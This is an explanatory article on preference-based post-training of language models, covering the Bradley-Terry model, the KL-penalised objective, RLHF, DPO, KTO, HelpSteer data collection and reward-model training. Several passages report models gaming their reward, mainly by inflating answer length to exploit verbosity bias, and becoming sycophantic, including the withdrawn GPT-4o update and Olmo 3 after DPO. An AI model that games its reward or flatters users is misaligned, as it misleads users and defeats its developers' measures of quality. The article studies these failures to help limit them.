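# Preference-based post-training of language models: the data each objective needs and how over-optimisation is limited

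## What preference training tries to do

Preference-based post-training adjusts a language model using judgements of its answers. A person, or another model standing in for one, records which of two answers is better, whether a single answer is good or bad, or how an answer scores on a quality such as helpfulness. Training then makes the better kind of answer more likely. Developers normally use it after pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, to make improvements that those two stages don't.

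### The limits of imitation

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. The resulting base model has absorbed a great deal of knowledge, but it continues text instead of answering, as *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to post-training, explains. Given a question, it may well produce more questions, because many web pages are lists of questions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) attributes the problem to the training objective, because predicting the next token of a web page is a different task from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

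Supervised fine-tuning narrows the gap by training the model to reproduce good answers that people have written to a set of prompts. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts for this stage of training InstructGPT. Imitation has limits, however. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, pointed out that the imitation loss treats an invented fact much like a harmless choice of synonym, and that it pushes the model to reproduce poor demonstrations along with good ones. Quality can also slip when the model continues from its own words, which differ from the human text it trained on. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) adds that an imitator cannot go far beyond the person it imitates. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the example of a misconception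 that half of all people hold, which a good model should know about but not assert in half of its answers.

Judging an output is easier than producing one. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) studied behaviours that people can recognise but not easily demonstrate, such as a backflip by a simulated robot whose body is nothing like a human's. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and took three to five seconds to pick the better clip. Similarly, many people who could not write an expert's answer can still tell which of two answers is more useful.

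The summarisation experiments of Stiennon and colleagues give some evidence that preference training can take a model past the standard of the people it first imitated. Labellers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human comparisons to the human-written reference summaries 61% of the time. For a supervised model ten times its size, the figure was 43%. The test is not entirely fair to imitation, since the preference data took thousands of labeller hours and the team could not afford to collect an equal amount of high-quality demonstrations. Labellers also disagree about which output is better, and those who trained InstructGPT agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons.

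### Policy, reward and the Bradley-Terry model

Suppose someone asks a model how long to boil an egg and, for simplicity, that the model can give only three answers: "Until it is done", "Eight minutes", and "Six minutes for a soft yolk, ten for a hard one".

The policy is the model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over answers, where $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that it gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The reference model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, is the frozen model from which the policy starts, usually the supervised fine-tuned one. A reward $r(x,y)$ is a number for how good an answer is. Suppose the reference model gives the three egg answers with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2.

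Nobody observes rewards directly. What raters supply is choices, and the Bradley-Terry model links the two. It assumes that the chance of one answer being preferred depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

With the rewards above, a rater would pick the third egg answer over the second 73% of the time and over the first 88% of the time. Christiano and colleagues compare this with Elo ratings in chess, where the difference in points between two players predicts how often one beats the other. As with Elo, the zero point is arbitrary, so adding 10 to every reward doesn't change the predictions.

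People do not always choose as this assumption predicts. Christiano and colleagues allowed for a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, because raters make mistakes at a constant rate even when one clip is far better. The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) lists two deeper problems. Preferences can be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, for instance when accuracy decides one comparison and brevity the next. No three reward values can reproduce such a cycle. Raters also differ from one another. If 60% of them always prefer the short answer and 40% always prefer the long one, the fitted model gives the short answer a slightly higher reward (a gap of about 0.4). It would give the same gap if every rater chose the short answer 60% of the time, so pairwise comparisons alone cannot distinguish the two populations.

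### The shared objective

A policy could chase reward without restraint, but the reward is an estimate, fitted to judgements of a limited set of answers, and it grows less reliable as the policy's answers move away from that set. Most methods of preference training therefore charge the policy for leaving the reference model. The usual measure of the distance is the KL divergence (short for Kullback-Leibler):

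$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The divergence is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. It is zero if the two models assign the same probabilities, and 0.37 nats if the reference model splits evenly between two answers and the policy favours one of them nine times in ten. The divergence is averaged over the policy's own answers, so it becomes large when the policy favours something the reference model would hardly ever write.

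The objective that the main methods share is then to maximise expected reward minus β times this divergence:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of prompts, and β sets how strongly drift is penalised. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty is meant to keep the policy from collapsing onto a single type of answer and to keep its answers close to those the reward model was trained on.

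This problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues take from earlier work and build on:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big), \qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

In words: take the probability that the reference model gives each answer, multiply it by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. For the egg question with β = 1:

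| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Optimal probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Until it is done" | 0.50 | 0 | 0.18 |
| "Eight minutes" | 0.30 | 1 | 0.29 |
| "Six minutes for a soft yolk, ten for a hard one" | 0.20 | 2 | 0.53 |

The best answer is now the most likely one, but the others keep some probability. The unchanged reference model has an expected reward of 0.70 and no KL penalty. Always giving the best answer would raise the reward to 2 but incur a penalty of 1.61 nats, for a net of 0.39. The optimal policy has an expected reward of 1.35 and a penalty of 0.32 nats, for a net of 1.03.

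No policy does better than $\pi^*$. Solving the formula for the reward gives $r = \beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \beta\log Z$, and substituting this into the objective leaves $\beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$ for each prompt $x$. The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is never positive and is zero only when the policy equals $\pi^*$.

The formula also shows that preference training only reweights answers the reference model could already produce. An answer that starts with zero probability stays at zero, and a very rare one needs a large reward to become common. This is one reason the earlier stages matter so much.

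Developers cannot compute the optimal policy directly from the formula because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer, which takes too much computation to estimate for real text. Instead, they train a policy to approximate it, using either reinforcement learning against a learned reward or a loss, derived from the same formula, that uses the policy itself in place of a learned reward.

### When longer answers win

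The closed-form solution is optimal for whatever reward is used, but that reward is only a proxy for the quality people want (the gold reward). Over-optimisation occurs when training keeps raising the proxy reward while the gold reward stalls or falls.

Answer length is a common example. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how raters find complex answers hard to evaluate and may take length as a sign of thoroughness. A reward model fitted to their choices learns to score longer answers higher, and the policy then learns to write more. The bias can be stronger in the reward model than in the raters. Stiennon and colleagues tested their reward models on summaries that editors had improved and shortened. Humans preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

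Longer answers can account for much of the gain from preference training, though the share varies a good deal with the data. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained Llama-7B models on three sets of preferences and compared answers of similar length before and after training. On WebGPT, a set of long-form questions with human judgements, answers grew from 100 to 230 tokens, and only 2% of the rise in reward remained once length was held constant. On technical questions from Stack Exchange, about half remained. The team then replaced the learned reward with one based only on how close an answer came to a target length. On WebGPT, the model trained this way won 56% of comparisons with the starting model, against 58% for the model trained on the learned reward.

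That result needs careful interpretation. The judges were language models, which may themselves favour length. Choosing the longest of eight answers from the starting model had a win rate of only 48%. Removing the KL penalty from the length-only training also lowered its win rate, to 53%, although the answers grew longer. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty prevents padding and repetition, so the policy has to lengthen answers by making them more descriptive. A longer answer can be better, but the concern is that a reward may not distinguish it from one that is merely longer.

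The problem persists in models newer than Llama-7B. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, report that models trained on human feedback still exploit a reward model's bias towards verbosity. They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that scores each answer relative to others sampled for the same prompt. Scaling the reward down for longer answers made the average answer significantly shorter without reducing the gain in reward, which means much of the extra length was unnecessary.

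### From simulated robots to direct methods

Later work followed the method that Christiano and colleagues used in 2017 to train agents on simulated robots and Atari games. While the agent practised, people compared clips of its behaviour, a network fitted a reward to their choices, and the agent learned to maximise that reward. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agent did, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach a new behaviour. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts, using more than 64,000 comparisons and the KL penalty. They also observed over-optimisation. As they optimised policies harder against an early reward model, labellers liked the summaries more at first and then less, until the model's scores were negatively correlated with human preference.

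InstructGPT extended this in 2022 from one task to the wide range of requests that customers sent to OpenAI. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations and ranked answers. Training had three steps: supervised fine-tuning, fitting a reward model, and reinforcement learning with a KL penalty at every token to limit over-optimisation. Labellers preferred answers from the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The procedure became known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

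It was also cumbersome because it involved several models at once and constant sampling from the policy. In 2023 Rafailov and colleagues showed that the closed form above lets a developer train on preference pairs with an ordinary classification loss and no separate reward model. They called the method direct preference optimisation (DPO) and tested it on models of up to 6 billion parameters. Other direct alignment methods followed, including some that need only good-or-bad ratings and some that don't use a reference model.

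### Beside checkable answers

Since then, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards has partly replaced preference-based training. In this method, a program rather than a rater or learned judge checks the outcome, such as whether the answer to a maths problem matches the reference answer or whether code passes its tests.

Some developers dropped learned rewards from reasoning training. In January 2025, DeepSeek trained R1-Zero directly from a base model with rule-based rewards for accuracy and format. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that a neural reward model may suffer from reward hacking (the policy exploiting its errors) in large-scale reinforcement learning. DeepSeek also wanted readable text, which rules about correctness did not cover. For the later R1, it added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly lowered performance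 but produced text that people found more readable.

More often, preference training remains a middle stage. *WildTrace* (2026) describes supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning as the typical ingredients of a modern recipe, and developers' reports support this. In *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI took its best DPO checkpoints at 7 and 13 billion parameters and trained them further on maths problems and on instructions with checkable constraints. The released Instruct models come from that last stage. Its *Olmo 3* (2025) keeps the same order for both the Think and the Instruct models, and also includes an experiment in reinforcement learning straight from the base model. *Limite 1B* (2026), a report on a small model, instead describes distillation from a teacher model, followed by one pass of DPO over about 18,000 pairs and then alternating rounds of reinforcement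 learning and supervised fine-tuning. All of these developers publish their recipes, and their practice is weak evidence about the largest commercial systems.

Preference data no longer always comes from contractors comparing two answers. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes how Olmo 3's developers built 125,000 of the pairs for its DPO stage without anyone judging the answers. They had Qwen3-32B write the chosen answer and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B write the rejected one, presuming that the larger model writes better. The study also found that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 sycophantically agreed with users more than twice as often after DPO, and that later reinforcement learning on checkable answers did not remove the increase.

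## Collecting feedback: pairs, binary ratings and scores

Each preference-training method needs a particular kind of feedback, so the kind a developer collects limits which methods they can use. A preference pair is a prompt with two answers, one of which is marked as better. A binary rating is a prompt with one answer, marked good or bad. Attribute scores are numerical ratings of separate qualities of a single answer, such as correctness or verbosity.

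### What each kind of record leaves out

A pair shows which answer is better but not whether either is any good, so two excellent answers and two useless ones produce the same record. Unless the rater also notes how strong the preference is, a narrow choice looks like an obvious one. Comparing every pair can also require many judgements, since four answers to a prompt make six pairs and ten make 45. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) therefore had raters score each answer separately in *HelpSteer*, an NVIDIA dataset, so that ten answers would need only ten ratings. Labellers who rank all the answers at once, as InstructGPT's did, avoid some of the repetition.

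A product can collect pairs by showing a user two answers and asking which is better. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* lists these side-by-side choices among the measurements the company takes when it tests a new model on a small number of users.

A binary rating records whether a single answer was good or bad, but not how good or bad, and it doesn't compare the answer with another. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) argue in *KTO* that binary ratings are cheaper and far more plentiful than pairs. Chat products can collect them through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, without paying raters.

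Those verdicts can mislead training, however, since people can like an answer because it flatters them. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT as an additional reward. The model became too flattering, and the company withdrew the update. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The update combined several changes, so the thumbs data may be only part of the cause.

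Attribute scores keep the most information but take raters the most effort, because they have to learn a separate scale for each quality. The scores don't show which of two answers with the same score is better. Natural sources of attribute scores are rarer. Forum votes come close, but they give one overall number rather than separate scores for qualities such as accuracy and wit. In *Margin Matching Preference Optimization*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024) scored replies to Reddit posts in 18 subject areas by upvotes minus downvotes.

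### What each objective needs

RLHF uses labels only to fit its reward model. After that it needs only prompts, because the policy generates new answers as it trains, usually with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). DPO trains on pairs stored in advance, which may come from a different model. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), introduced by Ethayarajh and colleagues, trains on stored binary ratings, which need not be evenly split between good and bad. ORPO trains on pairs without a reference model.

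NVIDIA collected HelpSteer for SteerLM, a form of attribute-conditioned training. One model learns to predict the scores and labels a larger set of answers with its predictions. The policy then learns to write answers that match requested scores. Developers can also combine DPO with a reward model. In iterative DPO, the policy writes several answers to each new prompt, and the reward model picks the best and worst as the next training pair.

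| Objective | Labels | Prompts | Reference model | Reward model | Fresh samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF with PPO | Pairs or scores, to fit the reward model | Labelled ones for the reward model, then unlabelled ones for the policy | Yes | Yes | Throughout training |
| DPO | Pairs | Those in the pairs | Yes | No | No |
| Iterative DPO | Pairs or scores, to fit the reward model | Unlabelled ones for each round | Yes | Yes | Every round |
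| ORPO | Pairs | Those in the pairs | No | No | No |
| KTO | Binary ratings | Those with ratings | Yes | No | No |
| SteerLM | Attribute scores | Scored ones, then a set with answers for fine-tuning | No | Yes, to predict the attributes | Optional |

KTO can also run without a reference model, which saves memory, but Ethayarajh and colleagues found that this version performed worse than the standard one.

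### HelpSteer2, from prompts to ratings

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong et al., 2024) describes the collection of a dataset of scored answers in enough detail to follow the process from start to finish.

More than 95% of the prompts came from ShareGPT, a site where people post their conversations with ChatGPT. The team kept only the users' side, since licence terms may restrict the use of ChatGPT's answers. It removed non-English prompts and prompts containing code, because the raters were fluent in English but not expected to know other languages, and had no coding expertise. It then sorted the rest into about 1,000 topics and drew equally from each, so that popular topics would not dominate. A model graded each prompt's complexity on a five-point scale, and the team gave the top level twice the weight of the others.

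The raters' abilities therefore limited what the dataset could cover. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) extended the coverage in *HelpSteer3-Preference* by hiring people with software engineering experience to judge code and fluent speakers to judge answers in 13 languages other than English.

HelpSteer2 has two answers to each prompt, always from different sources. Most came from NVIDIA's own models, of several sizes and generations, while about 8% came from the open model Mixtral and about 6% from people. The first HelpSteer had four answers to each prompt, all from one model. The team cut the number to two to reduce the mental load on raters.

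About 1,000 raters then scored the answers from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Each rater scored the two answers to a prompt one after the other, which made the scores better calibrated. Three people rated each sample, and two more rated it if the first three differed by more than two points on helpfulness. Each sample had 3.41 raters on average.

To measure agreement, the team used a weighted version of Cohen's kappa:

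$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}$$

Here $O_{ij}$ is the share of answers to which one rater gave score $i$ and another gave score $j$, and $E_{ij}$ is the share expected if the two raters scored independently. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Because the formula squares each difference, a disagreement between 0 and 4 counts sixteen times as much as one between 0 and 1.

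| Attribute | First ratings | After improvements | After filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.715 | 0.793 |
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.706 | 0.791 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.536 | 0.548 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.387 | 0.428 |
| Complexity | 0.293 | 0.416 | 0.427 |

Some of the improvement came from clearer instructions, such as how to rate helpfulness when the prompt is unclear. At least two people reviewed every annotation, and the vendor removed the work of raters who consistently disagreed with the others. If there were more than three ratings, the team kept the three closest together. It then dropped any prompt whose remaining helpfulness scores differed by more than two points, which removed about 10% of the samples. The whole process removed about half of all annotations.

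The final 0.791 overstates how well two new raters would agree on the same answers, because part of the rise comes from discarding the ratings that disagreed. Agreement on coherence is low partly because nearly all the answers were coherent, with an average score of 3.64 out of 4, and when scores hardly vary, a few disagreements are enough to bring kappa down.

The finished dataset has 21,362 answers, with three sets of scores kept for each, or about 64,000 sets in all. If those are half of the sets that raters produced, the total was about 128,000.

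### What conversion discards

The 21,362 answers belong to 10,681 prompts, and the team set aside 5% of the data for validation. To make DPO pairs from the rest, it marked the answer with the higher helpfulness score as chosen and discarded pairs with equal scores. This left 7,221 pairs from roughly 10,150 prompts, so the team lost about 29% of its training data to ties.

A good part of the data discarded as ties could have been useful, because a five-point scale is evidently too coarse to record many real preferences. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had raters score answers and also compare them directly, on a scale from "much better" for one to "much better" for the other. The preferences had a correlation of 0.90 with the differences in helpfulness scores, but where those scores were equal, raters still consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of cases.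 In early experiments, the team also found that pairs derived from scores worked comparatively poorly for training Bradley-Terry reward models.

The remaining pairs also lose information. A one-point gap and a four-point gap are both recorded only as a preference for the better answer, and the scores that might explain the choice are discarded. An example from HelpSteer2's guidelines for raters shows what happens at each step. The prompt contains a paragraph about a pop song and asks for a yes or no answer on whether it includes any religious comments.

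| Form of the record | "No" | "There are no religious comments in the paragraph." |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute scores | Helpfulness 4, correctness 4, coherence 4, complexity 0, verbosity 0 | Helpfulness 3, correctness 4, coherence 4, complexity 1, verbosity 2 |
| Preference pair | Chosen | Rejected |
| Binary ratings made from the pair | Good | Bad |
| Binary ratings made from scores, with helpfulness of 3 or more as good | Good | Good |

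The pair records which answer was preferred, but not that the second answer's only fault is wordiness. Splitting the pair into one good and one bad rating therefore labels a fully correct answer as bad. The opposite error occurs when both answers are poor, because the less poor one is labelled good. Ethayarajh and colleagues converted their data this way, turning $n$ pairs into $2n$ ratings, and called the underlying assumption naive. KTO still performed well on the converted data, so some mislabelling of this kind is tolerable.

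Applying a threshold to scores gives more accurate binary ratings, but loses the order of any two answers on the same side of the threshold. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest also giving more weight to answers with extreme scores. Binary ratings can't be converted back into the original scores, and they yield pairs only where the same prompt has both a good answer and a bad one. Collecting the more detailed feedback is therefore safer if there is any chance of needing it later.

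### Near-ties and preference strength

When HelpSteer2's raters compared answers directly, they could not call them equal. They could avoid choosing only by declaring that neither answer was valid. The team wanted raters to look closely at small differences instead of staying neutral. It then averaged the three closest judgements for each pair and rounded the result to a whole number. The result was zero if, for example, two raters slightly preferred the first answer and one slightly preferred the second. The team left the 22% of pairs that rounded to zero out of training because such weak preferences might only add noise.

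Another option is to keep near-ties and tell the model that they are close. With an ordinary pair, the training target is a probability of 1 that the chosen answer wins. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that would require an infinite gap between the rewards, so training keeps pushing them apart even if the rater barely had a preference. Kim and colleagues replace the 1 with a probability that depends on the difference in score, $m$:

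$$p(y_w \succ y_l) = \sigma(\gamma\, m)$$

$y_w$ is the chosen answer, $y_l$ is the rejected one and γ sets how quickly the target approaches 1 as the chosen answer's lead grows. If γ is 0.5, a one-point lead gives a target of 0.62 and a six-point lead gives 0.95.

Kim and colleagues tested this on Gemma, an open model from Google, with GPT-4 grading the answers out of ten. On the Reddit data, ordinary DPO lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 6.84 to 6.49, while the softened targets raised it to 7.23. On data that GPT-4 had scored, the gap was much smaller, with 7.40 for DPO and 7.53 for the softened targets. The Reddit comparison may be somewhat unfair to DPO because the team sampled evenly across all vote differences, so DPO was trained on many near-ties that a developer could have filtered out. Earlier work had found that training only on large differences gives better models.

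Raters can also state the strength of a preference directly. HelpSteer2-Preference records it as $m = 1$, 2 or 3, for "slightly better", "better" and "much better". If $\Delta r$ is the reward of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one, the paper compares three losses for a reward model:

$$-\log\sigma(\Delta r), \qquad -\log\sigma(\Delta r - m), \qquad -m\log\sigma(\Delta r)$$

The first ignores strength, the second asks for a wider gap when the preference is stronger, and the third in effect repeats a pair up to three times. On RewardBench, which tests how often a reward model gives the better of two answers the higher score, the first two both reached 91.5% and the third reached 92.7%. The third had no clear advantage when used with DPO. The three corresponding versions of DPO scored between 52.6 and 52.9 on Arena-Hard, a test with difficult user questions, with margins of error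 of almost three points. Recording strength takes little extra effort once a rater has read both answers, but the evidence that it improves the final model is weak.

Strength labels from different groups of raters may not be comparable. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, raters from Scale AI compared answers to general, scientific and coding prompts, and their preferences clustered around "better". Raters from a company called Translated handled the multilingual prompts, and their preferences clustered around no preference. Wang and colleagues suspect that Scale AI's raters had learned to judge more firmly, although the multilingual prompts may also have been easier, leaving less difference between the answers. If the vendor is the cause, a loss that multiplies by strength gives extra weight to the vendor whose raters are trained to use stronger labels.

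### Disagreement that is not error

Raters may disagree because one of them missed a mistake or because they want different things, and filtering out large disagreements does not separate the two cases. Wang and colleagues acknowledged this when they set HelpSteer2's limit on disagreement at two points, a compromise meant to allow some differences of taste. HelpSteer3-Preference applied a similar limit because a larger disagreement suggests either a very subjective task or raters who overlooked something. In both datasets, the prompts that people disagree about most are the most likely to be missing.

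Keeping those prompts does not by itself protect the minority's view. In the earlier case, where 60% of raters prefer one answer and 40% the other, suppose the reference model gives the two equally often. By the closed-form solution, training with β = 1 produces a policy that gives them in a ratio of 60 to 40. With β = 0.1, the majority's answer becomes about 58 times as likely as the other, so the model almost always gives an answer that only 60% of raters prefer. But Ethayarajh and colleagues show that if the reference model favours the minority's answer strongly enough, the optimal DPO policy still gives that answer more often.

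Recording more than the rater's choice helps with some of these cases. Raters for both of the HelpSteer preference sets had to write a short reason for each choice, which can show whether a disagreement is about fact or style. A verbosity score can also help, because two people who disagree about whether an answer is too long may still agree on how verbose it is. Users can then choose how verbose they want a model trained on that score to be.

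### Human and AI raters

A language model can do the rating instead. The best-known early example is UltraFeedback, from 2023, in which GPT-4 rated answers to 64,000 prompts from 1 to 10 on criteria such as helpfulness and instruction-following. HelpSteer2, which used paid human raters, acknowledges that AI labels are typically cheaper and faster to obtain. HelpSteer3-Preference used more than 6,400 people to label about 40,000 pairs, with three to five people judging each pair. It also acknowledges that GPT-4 was an improvement on the crowd workers and volunteers who labelled the first public datasets with few quality controls.

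An AI judge has consistent biases too, however, including one towards an answer's position. Wang and colleagues report that HelpSteer2's human raters preferred the second answer in 41.6% of cases and the first in 36.5%, which may reflect a habit of favouring whatever they read last or better answers in second place. They contrast that gap of about five points with earlier tests of GPT-4 and Claude as judges, where the position bias ranged from 25% to 75%. A developer can detect position bias by asking the judge again with the answers swapped, which doubles the number of judgements.

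Favouritism towards related models is harder to remove. GPT-4 tends to rate its own answers, and those of models trained to write like it, above others, and a reward model trained on its judgements can learn the same bias. Wang and colleagues found signs of this when they compared their best reward model with Skywork's, whose training data included GPT-4 judgements. Skywork's model was ahead by 10.8 to 19.2 percentage points on test questions where GPT-4 had labelled the correct choice, but by at most 2.2 points where people had. The two models differed in other respects, so the cause isn't certain, but the pattern fits Skywork's model having partly learned to predict GPT-4's judgements. A test with AI-made labels can therefore overstate the accuracy of a model trained on such labels.

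The 2025 evidence for human raters is encouraging but indirect. After filtering, rater agreement in HelpSteer3-Preference reached a weighted kappa of 0.890, and reward models trained on it scored about 10 percentage points higher than the best earlier ones on two newer benchmarks. Those earlier models differed in more than their labels, so the improvement can't be attributed to human raters alone. Wang and colleagues also argue that AI labels can be no better than the model that judges the responses, and put GPT-4's accuracy on RewardBench at 86%, though this limit rises as judge models improve. The researchers knew of no direct evidence on whether a model can replace a specialist in, for example, chemistry or Korean, and pointed out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to label data.

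Licence terms may prevent some commercial developers from using GPT-4's ratings, however accurate the ratings are. OpenAI's terms of use, as Wang and colleagues quoted them in 2023, forbade customers to use its models' output to develop competing models.

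## Training a reward model and optimising against it

RLHF works in two stages, first fitting a reward model to the collected judgements and then training the policy against it.

### Fitting a score to pairs

A reward model is usually a language model with a different final layer. Where the original layer predicted the next token, the new one converts the model's internal representation of the end of an answer into a single number. In training, the model scores both answers in a preference pair, and the developer adjusts its weights to reduce the Bradley-Terry loss:

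$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

As before, $y_w$ and $y_l$ are the chosen and rejected answers, and θ is the model's weights. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, describes this as logistic regression on reward differences.

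| Chosen score minus rejected score | Predicted chance of the rater's choice | Loss | Pull towards a wider gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 0.12 |

The last column is the size of the loss's gradient, which equals one minus the predicted probability. Pairs that the model ranks wrongly therefore influence training much more than pairs it already ranks correctly and confidently. Suppose 73 of 100 raters prefer the first of two answers. At a gap of 1, each of those 73 labels contributes a gradient of size 0.27 that widens the gap, and each of the other 27 contributes one of size 0.73 that narrows it. The two totals are equal, so training settles on the gap that predicts the observed split.

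The training loss also amplifies the effect of wrong labels. Once the reward model has learned to rank a kind of answer correctly, a mislabelled pair of such answers produces a large loss, so it changes the model's weights more than a correctly labelled pair does.

### The offset that pairs leave open

The Bradley-Terry loss compares only answers to the same prompt, so adding a number $f(x)$ to the scores of all the answers to prompt $x$ leaves the loss unchanged. The zero point of the rewards is therefore arbitrary and can differ between prompts. A reward model might score three answers about boiling eggs 0, 1 and 2, and three answers about tax 100, 101 and 102. Wang and colleagues point out in *HelpSteer2* that a response that scores 4 on one prompt is not necessarily better than a response that scores 2 on another.

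In theory, the offset $f(x)$ does not change the closed-form solution, because adding it to the reward multiplies both the numerator and $Z(x)$ by $\exp(f(x)/\beta)$, and the two factors cancel. But training works from samples, and an algorithm that compares answers across prompts can treat an answer as good only because its prompt has a high offset. Wang and colleagues consider this a difficulty for alignment. It matters less for algorithms that compare only answers to the same prompt.

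Regression on attribute scores fixes the offset. The HelpSteer2 reward model has five outputs, one for each quality that the raters scored, and training minimises the squared error:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5}\big(\hat{s}_k(x,y) - s_k\big)^2$$

$s_k$ is the raters' score for quality $k$ and $\hat{s}_k$ is the prediction. Shifting all the predictions for a prompt would move them away from the raters' scores and raise the loss, so a 4 means roughly the same thing across prompts, provided raters use the scale consistently. A second advantage, according to Wang and colleagues, is that a model with a separate output for verbosity is less likely to treat length as a sign of helpfulness.

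Optimisation still requires a single score, so the team combined three of the outputs as 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence. With these weights, the raters' scores for the earlier question about religious comments in a paragraph combine to 7.6 for "No" and 6.95 for the full sentence. The team chose the weights that best separated chosen from rejected answers in RewardBench, so its results on that benchmark may be slightly inflated.

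### Optimising without new labels

In the second stage, the reward model is frozen and a developer needs only prompts. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open post-training recipe, took 75,815 prompts from HH-RLHF, a set of comparisons that Anthropic released in 2022. Its developers did not use the original answers and labels during training. Instead, an open reward model from Skywork scored the policy's answers. They preferred this to DPO because the feedback then applies to what the policy itself writes.

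The simplest procedure, best-of-n sampling, involves no training. The model writes n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. In the egg example, the reference model gives the best answer 20% of the time. With four samples, the chance that at least one is the best answer is $1 - 0.8^4$, or 59%, and with 16 it is 97%. However, the model must generate n answers for every request instead of one.

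PPO changes the policy itself, in a loop:

1. The policy answers a batch of prompts, and the software records the probability of each token.
2. The reward model scores each finished answer. The KL penalty subtracts $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ at every token.
3. A value model predicts, at each token, how much reward is still to come. The advantage, $A_t$, measures how much better the outcome was than predicted.
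4. A few gradient steps make tokens with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. The policy then writes new answers.

In the fourth step, PPO maximises a clipped objective:

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big)$$

$\rho_t$ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when it was sampled. With ε = 0.2, raising the probability of a better-than-expected token by more than 20% does not increase the objective any further. Clipping limits how far the policy moves on one batch, and the KL penalty limits how far it drifts over the whole run.

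GRPO removes the value model. The policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and each answer's advantage is its distance from the group's average reward, in standard deviations:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

$G$ is the number of answers in the group. If four egg answers score 0, 0, 1 and 2, their advantages are about −0.90, −0.90, 0.30 and 1.51. Adding 100 to every score leaves these values unchanged, so the prompt's offset cancels out. If all four answers score the same, every advantage is zero and the reward provides no training signal for that prompt.

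| Procedure | Models it trains | Frozen models in memory | Where the main cost falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | None | Policy, reward model | Every answer a user requests |
| PPO | Policy, value model | Reference model, reward model | Training |
| GRPO | Policy | Reference model, reward model | Training, with several answers per prompt |

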